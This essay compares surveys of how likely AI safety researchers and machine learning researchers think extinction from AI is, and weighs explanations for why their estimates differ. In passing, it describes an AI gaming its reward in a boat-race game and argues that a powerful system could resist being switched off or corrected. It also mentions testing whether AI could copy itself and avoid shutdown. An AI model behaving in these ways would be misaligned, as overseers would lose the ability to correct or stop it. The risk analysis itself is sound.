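The general existential risk experts are the group nearest to the people in the safety-community surveys, and the AI experts are the nearest to machine learning researchers. Neither match is close, because a general expert may know more about pandemics than about AI, and an AI expert may work on safety. The general experts' median is 1.6 times the AI experts', but this ratio understates the gap between safety researchers and machine learning researchers if many of the AI experts worked on safety.

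The intervals overlap from 1.9 to 10 percent, so the true ratio could be well above 1.6, or the AI experts could be the more worried group. One group in the tournament had only 15 people, which is too few to measure the gap precisely, however well the organisers chose them.

Its estimates are more informative about the choice of event. Even the most worried group gave less than 5 percent, while the 2026 summit respondents gave 25 percent. The tournament's question was about extinction alone, and the summit's also covered permanent disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If every case counted by the summit respondents were an AI takeover, their 25 percent would become

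0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6 percent

for extinction, close to the tournament's 4.75 percent. The two groups answered four years apart and Greenblatt's figure is one person's opinion, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The largest disagreement in the tournament was between the experts and the superforecasters. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and the two groups' intervals overlap only between 0.49 and 0.75 percent. Safety researchers' and machine learning researchers' estimates may both be high by the standards of professional forecasters, although people who compare the two groups sometimes treat machine learning researchers as the sceptics.

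### The 2026 panel question

In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10 percent of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. The Greek news site Insider.gr, drawing on a Bloomberg article, gives these medians:

| Period | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
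| By 2050 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| By 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |

Extinction would also count, so a consistent expert with the median view could give extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of at most 5 percent. The same expert could still answer 10 percent to AI Impacts' general question, because that question has no time limit and includes permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

The panel also considered harms that leave people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That is far less severe than permanent disempowerment, but a question about deaths can leave out both.

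Forecasters in both groups roughly doubled their estimates of mass death when they assumed rapid progress. A survey could therefore find an about twofold gap between safety researchers and machine learning researchers even if they agreed on how dangerous a given AI system would be, as long as one group expected such systems much sooner.

Insider.gr gives a single median for all the AI experts, so it is unclear from these figures whether those who work on safety were more worried than the rest. The panel's results are useful here mainly because people who chose to study AI and people selected for their forecasting record answered the same question, and their medians for 2100 differed by only 2.6 percentage points.

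### How far the results support a factor of two

In the previous section, the matched gap between surveys was a factor of about two. Two of the comparisons in this section give probabilities for roughly the right groups. The ratio is 1.8 between machine learning authors who had thought a lot and those who had thought little, and 1.6 between existential risk experts and AI experts. On the HLMI question, the ratio between the two groups of machine learning authors is 1.

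These results are weaker evidence of a small gap than they appear to be, because they mix the two populations. Suppose that 100 of the 1,113 authors who had thought a lot about advanced AI were safety researchers with a median of 25 percent, and that the other 1,013 gave much the same answers as everyone else in the survey. The median of all 1,113 is the 557th answer, so the safety researchers would hardly move it. The AI Impacts data could therefore look the same whether safety researchers' estimates were twice or five times as high as those of their colleagues.

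The tournament is better evidence on this point because it had a separate group of risk specialists, but that group had only 15 members. Field's survey separated the groups most clearly and found a large difference in attitude, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the survey cannot show how large the difference would be in probabilities. A factor of two remains a reasonable estimate, but it still rests mostly on surveys that different people designed for different purposes.

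### A study that would settle the size of the gap

A better study would use two lists, one of people who have published at the venues AI Impacts uses, and one of safety organisations' staff and people who have written safety papers. Everyone would receive the same payment, deadline and vague invitation. Respondents would also describe their main work, so that a safety researcher who publishes at NeurIPS would count as a safety researcher whichever list they came from.

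The organisers would then assign wordings at random within each group. One half could estimate the chance of extinction alone and the other half the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the cause and period fixed. The gap would be the difference between the groups on the same wording. The effect of the wording on the gap would be

(safety, broad − safety, narrow) − (machine learning, broad − machine learning, narrow)

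where each term is a group's mean answer. If the result is zero, the broad wording adds the same number of percentage points in both groups.

The difficulty is finding enough safety researchers. Suppose that *N* of them answer, half on each wording, and that their answers vary as much as in the summit survey, with a standard deviation of 24 points. With a much larger machine learning sample, the margin of error for this calculation is about

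2 × 24 × √(4/N) = 96/√N percentage points

| Safety researchers who answer | Margin of error for the effect of wording on the gap |
|---|---|
| 59, as in the summit survey | 12.5 points |
| 200, about as many responses as all the safety-community surveys since 2020 | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

Measuring the gap between the two groups takes far fewer people. With 59 safety researchers answering one wording, the margin of error is about 6 points. The mean in the summit survey (34.1 percent) was about 16 points higher than the mean on AI Impacts' general question in December 2024 (18.3 percent), so a study of ordinary size could show whether the gap is real and roughly how large it is. Such a study could also detect a very large effect of wording, such as the one in the "1 in X" experiment. AI Impacts' control question raised machine learning researchers' mean by only about 3 points,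 and the study could not detect an effect that small unless the same people answered both wordings. Asking each person both questions in random order would give more precision, but the first answer might influence the second.

The organisers should also ask when respondents expect powerful AI, because the 2026 panel reacted strongly to the assumption of rapid progress. They should publish both the medians and the share of each group whose estimates exceed each of several fixed probabilities.

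AI Impacts could run a smaller version by adding one question to its next survey about whether the respondent's main work is reducing catastrophic risk from AI. If the sample were as large as in 2023 and 3 percent said yes (a hypothetical figure), the survey would have answers from about 83 safety researchers, more than the summit survey published. These researchers would come from the same list as the other respondents, receive the same invitation in the same month, and answer the same randomly assigned questions about extinction. The survey would still miss governance researchers who do not publish at the six venues.

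## What could explain the gap that remains

After matching, safety researchers still give estimates about twice as high as machine learning researchers do. There are four main explanations, and more than one could be true. People who already think the risk is high may choose to work on it. People who study the risk may come to think it is higher. Colleagues in a small field may adopt one another's estimates. Or perhaps both groups are guessing, because neither can forecast an event like this.

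### Selection by belief

Machine learning researchers disagree so widely that selection alone could produce the gap, without anyone changing their mind.

In December 2024, as Portfolio reports, 51 percent of machine learning researchers gave at least 10 percent to extinction or severe disempowerment, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Imagine a field that recruits at random from the 51 percent and takes nobody else. The share of its recruits who give at least 25 percent is

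26 / 51 = 51 percent

so their median is at least 25 percent. Hanania gives the 75th percentile of the same survey as 25 percent, which puts the recruits' median at 25 percent exactly. The median in the 2026 summit survey was also 25 percent.

The potential recruits' mean is also close to the summit mean of 34.1 percent. Hanania puts the 25th percentile at 1 percent, so of every 100 researchers, about 25 gave between 0 and 1 percent and another 24 gave between 1 and 10. These 49 contribute between 0.2 and 2.7 points to the overall mean of 18.2 percent. The 51 potential recruits contribute the rest, so their mean must be between 30 and 35 percent.

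Machine learning also has many potential recruits to safety research. If respondents were typical of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited, about 10,000 of them would put the risk at 10 percent or more. Only one in fifty of these 10,000 would have to change careers to supply 200 safety researchers.

This calculation shows that selection alone could explain the gap, but not that it did. A cut-off other than 10 percent could have given a different median, and the summit question also covered causes other than AI. Most importantly, if safety researchers had started with ordinary estimates and raised them later, the medians would be the same.

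Weaker selection would also reproduce the median. If researchers who give at least 25 percent were 2.8 times as likely as everyone else to enter the field, they would make up half of the recruits. But a third of the recruits would then give less than 10 percent. At the summit, no more than a quarter gave less than 14 percent, so selection would have to be stronger than this to explain why so few answers were low.

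Selection may also affect machine learning researchers. Kestin and Soares mention career choice as a possible reason for low estimates among AI researchers, since someone who thinks a technology may kill everyone is less likely to spend a career building it.

If selection is the main cause, people should have high estimates before they start work in AI safety, and their estimates should change little afterwards. No survey in this comparison recorded estimates from before people entered the field. The nearest evidence is from the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, where most respondents had become less worried about one scenario since entering the field, so opinions evidently change after people join.

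### What people learn from the arguments

Specialists usually know things about their subject that other people don't, and the case for extinction risk takes some time to follow. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, explained it in a talk for computer scientists. The talk illustrates the alignment problem with a program trained to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for points, so the boat circled in a corner where it could keep collecting them and never finished. Human values are much harder to specify than winning a race.

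The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, one of the ideas in Field's familiarity test. Even a robot that only fetches coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not fetch coffee afterwards. A powerful system would therefore resist correction, so people might have only one chance to get its goals right. A researcher who has never come across this argument cannot have taken it into account when answering a survey.

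Gates interviewed 86 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The interviews were held over video in February and March 2022 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so that the sample would not be mainly worried people. Gates asked about the benefits and dangers of AI in general, then about when machines might be able to do a chief executive's job, and later presented several arguments for extinction risk to see how people responded.

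About 76 percent had heard of AI safety, but only about 39 percent had heard of AI alignment, and not all of those could have defined it. This is good evidence that most machine learning researchers had not studied the subject at the time, but it doesn't show how much studying it would have changed their estimates. Gates also warned that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interviews, may have made people more likely to see the world as unstable.

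If knowledge is the main cause of the gap, estimates should rise when people learn the arguments, whatever they thought before. The Harvard event in March 2026 gives some support for this. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

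Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after, choosing among seven ranges of probability. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people chose the same range both times, but 29 chose a higher range the second time and six chose a lower one.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
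|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Among people who knew a little, estimates rose 12 points in about an hour, which is three-quarters of the 16-point gap between the means of the summit survey and the latest AI Impacts survey. One would also expect the pattern in the table if newcomers had more to learn. The groups started from similar estimates, so the pattern is not due to the more familiar people having already reached the top of the scale.

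However, these people had chosen to hear about a book with that title, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. They answered the second survey the same evening, so the change may not have lasted. They also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments could have made their previous knowledge seem very limited. Field's experiment found no clear effect from a short text, but most of its participants were authors who had not sought out the subject.

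One Harvard result fits selection better than knowledge as an explanation for the gap. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the arguments gave no higher estimates than people who had read little, although they should have if knowledge raises estimates. Such a difference may still exist outside the audience, because people who knew little and were not worried had no reason to come. In AI Impacts' much broader sample, authors who had thought a lot about advanced AI were only slightly more worried than those who had not.

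### Eight weeks of discussion between opponents

A much longer test took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in which 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger worked together to investigate why they disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

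The sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, discussed it online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
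| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the large ratio between the medians does not measure the gap between two professions. The small change in the sceptics' median is more informative. It rose by 0.02 percentage points after about two working weeks on the subject, and it should have risen more if the typical sceptic lacked only knowledge of the arguments.

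The gap narrowed almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates, often for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants did so, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The two sides may not have fully understood each other, but the organisers found moderate evidence against this because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

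That omission may matter a great deal. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and multiplication gives them a reason. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, its probability is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33 percent

But if survival requires five such things, the chance of survival is 33 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 67 percent. Two people can agree about every step they discuss and still give very different estimates, because they disagree about which outcome requires several things to happen.

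Sceptical participants tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered rapid human extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The two groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

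Much of the disagreement was about timing. Over a thousand years, the medians for a severe outcome were 40 and 30 percent, although this included a halving of the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction. Machine learning researchers probably do not resemble the sceptics in this respect, since adding a 100-year limit to the AI Impacts survey question barely lowered their answers.

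The collaboration is therefore evidence against the idea that anyone who learns the arguments becomes worried. Knowledge could still explain the gap if people learn something from years of technical work that they cannot learn from 80 hours of reading. Most of the sceptics were general forecasters, and machine learning researchers might respond differently.

Knowledge and selection may also work together. If an argument for extinction risk convinces one in ten people who hear it, and those who are convinced join the field, safety researchers will know the argument well and give high estimates. The other nine also know the argument, but a survey of safety researchers would not include them.

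### Influence within a small community

Safety researchers often work at the same few organisations, read the same forums and attend the same meetings. A newcomer without a firm estimate will hear one from colleagues and may reasonably assume they have thought about it for longer. High estimates may then spread through the field even if only a few people worked them out independently. A reader of the collaboration's results suggested that safety researchers also have a motive to believe high estimates, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while the superforecasters would have lost little by admitting a mistake.

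The collaboration found some evidence that peers matter. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may defer to their peers, or may take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new information. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, but they could not tell which applied.

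If social influence helps explain the gap, people in the same workplace should give similar estimates, and newcomers' estimates should move towards those of their colleagues, whether upwards or downwards. The much higher estimates from MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey fit this pattern, but only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, and people who choose to work there probably already shared its outlook.

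The strongest evidence against social influence is how much safety researchers disagree. Answers in the summit survey ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half spanned 36 percentage points. A community that pushed its members towards a shared number would have produced a narrower range. It could still push them towards a shared attitude, such as that estimates below 5 percent are naive, and no published answer was below 5 percent.

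Machine learning researchers have colleagues too. Someone whose whole department treats extinction as science fiction may give a low number for social reasons, and the large number of respondents does not remove this problem. If people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* opinions are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.2, the 59 summit respondents are worth about 4.7 independent opinions, and the 1,489 respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey are worth about 5.0. Machine learning researchers work in more places and on more varied problems, so their errors are probably less correlated than safety researchers' errors. If so, the advantage of their survey comes mainly from that variety and hardly at all from its size.

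### No record to check against

Forecasters improve when they find out how wrong their earlier forecasts were. Nobody can do this for human extinction, and neither safety research nor machine learning gives people practice with comparable events. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI Impacts' researchers similarly urge caution about their own results, because prediction is difficult even for experts who know the technology and its past progress.

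Superforecasters' exceptional record covers only questions whose answers are now known. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, they often agreed with AI experts about developments over the next few years but disagreed about extinction. Accurate short-term forecasts therefore wouldn't show which group to trust about the risk of extinction by the end of the century.

Without feedback, people can keep their starting assumptions even after long discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Such persistence is common in research, though not universal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed said that adversarial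 collaboration had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24 percent said it had not, and 41 percent called it complicated.

Near-term events may not narrow the disagreement much either. The most useful question the 2023 participants identified for narrowing it was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would, on average, reduce the disagreement between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

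Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25 percent would move to 6.2 percent if a favourable event with a 20 percent chance happened, and to 29.7 percent if it did not. A sceptic who starts at 1 percent would move to 3.4 percent if an event with the same chance happened, and to 0.4 percent if it did not. Even if the concerned person moved down to 6.2 percent and the sceptic up to 3.4 percent, their estimates would still differ by a factor of nearly two.

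The lack of a track record explains why the disagreement lasts, since nothing corrects the estimates, but not why safety researchers are the more worried group. If both groups were guessing at random, neither should give consistently higher estimates. Something else must either sort people into the two fields by how worried they are or change their estimates after they join.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

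The most useful study would follow people from before they enter AI safety until several years afterwards.

| Explanation | Estimates before entry | Estimates after entry | Estimates of people who study the arguments but do not join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by belief | Already high | Change little | Change little |
| Knowledge | Ordinary | Rise | Rise too |
| Social influence | Ordinary | Move towards those of close colleagues | Change little |
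| No forecasting record | No prediction | Vary with the wording of the question | Vary with the wording of the question |

With such data, the gap between the group means can be split into selection and changes after entry. If machine learning researchers average 18 percent, and future safety researchers average 28 percent before they enter the field and 34 percent five years later, selection accounts for 10 points of the 16-point gap and changes after entry for the other six. The 28 percent is invented, but the 18 and 34 percent are close to the real group means.

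The study would have to keep following people who leave. If five recruits estimate the risk at 20 percent and five at 40, and the first five quit because they see little danger, the mean rises from 30 to 40 percent even though nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who surveyed only current staff would mistake this rise for an effect of learning or social pressure.

A practical first step would be to survey applicants to AI safety training programmes. Applicants who narrowly miss a place should resemble those who narrowly get one. If organisers surveyed both groups before the decision and again a year or two later, any difference in how their estimates changed would mostly reflect the effect of entering the field rather than selection. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of social influence, organisers could pay a random half of the rejected applicants to study the programme's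 reading on their own.

Such a study would still not show who is right. Many of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers in 2030, and these will at least show which side better predicted AI developments over those years. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect trust in forecasts for 2100.

### How much weight each group deserves

If selection explains the gap, a high median among safety researchers adds almost nothing to what the wider survey already shows. The sensible correction is to pool the two groups, and safety researchers are so few that the combined median would be close to the machine learning researchers' median, which was 10 percent in the latest round. The safety researchers could still be right, since people who correctly recognised a danger would also choose to work on it. Selection is therefore a reason to give less weight to their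 agreement with one another, but not to their reasons for concern.

If the gap remains because safety researchers know more about the risk, a reader should move most of the way towards their estimate of 25 percent, as one would give more weight to a structural engineer than to a bricklayer on whether a bridge will stand. The comparison is generous to safety researchers, because engineers can learn from bridges that have fallen, while safety researchers have no past human extinction to learn from.

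Social influence is a reason to count each close-knit group as only a few independent opinions. Extra weight should then go to estimates from people who reached their view before joining the group or who disagree with their colleagues. For example, a safety researcher at a pessimistic organisation who gives 5 percent is more informative than a colleague who gives 80 percent. Similarly, a machine learning researcher in an unconcerned department who gives 50 percent is more informative than a colleague who gives a low estimate.

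Any weighted average of these two medians lies between 10 and 25 percent, so the choice among these three explanations changes a reader's estimate by a factor of 2.5 at most. The lack of a forecasting record is a bigger concern, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. Hanania notes that non-experts can usually trust experts who agree, but that experts on this question disagree. A reader who gives both groups little weight has no reason to stay between 10 and 25 percent, and could end up near the sceptics' 0.12 percent or well above the safety researchers' median, depending on which arguments the reader finds convincing.
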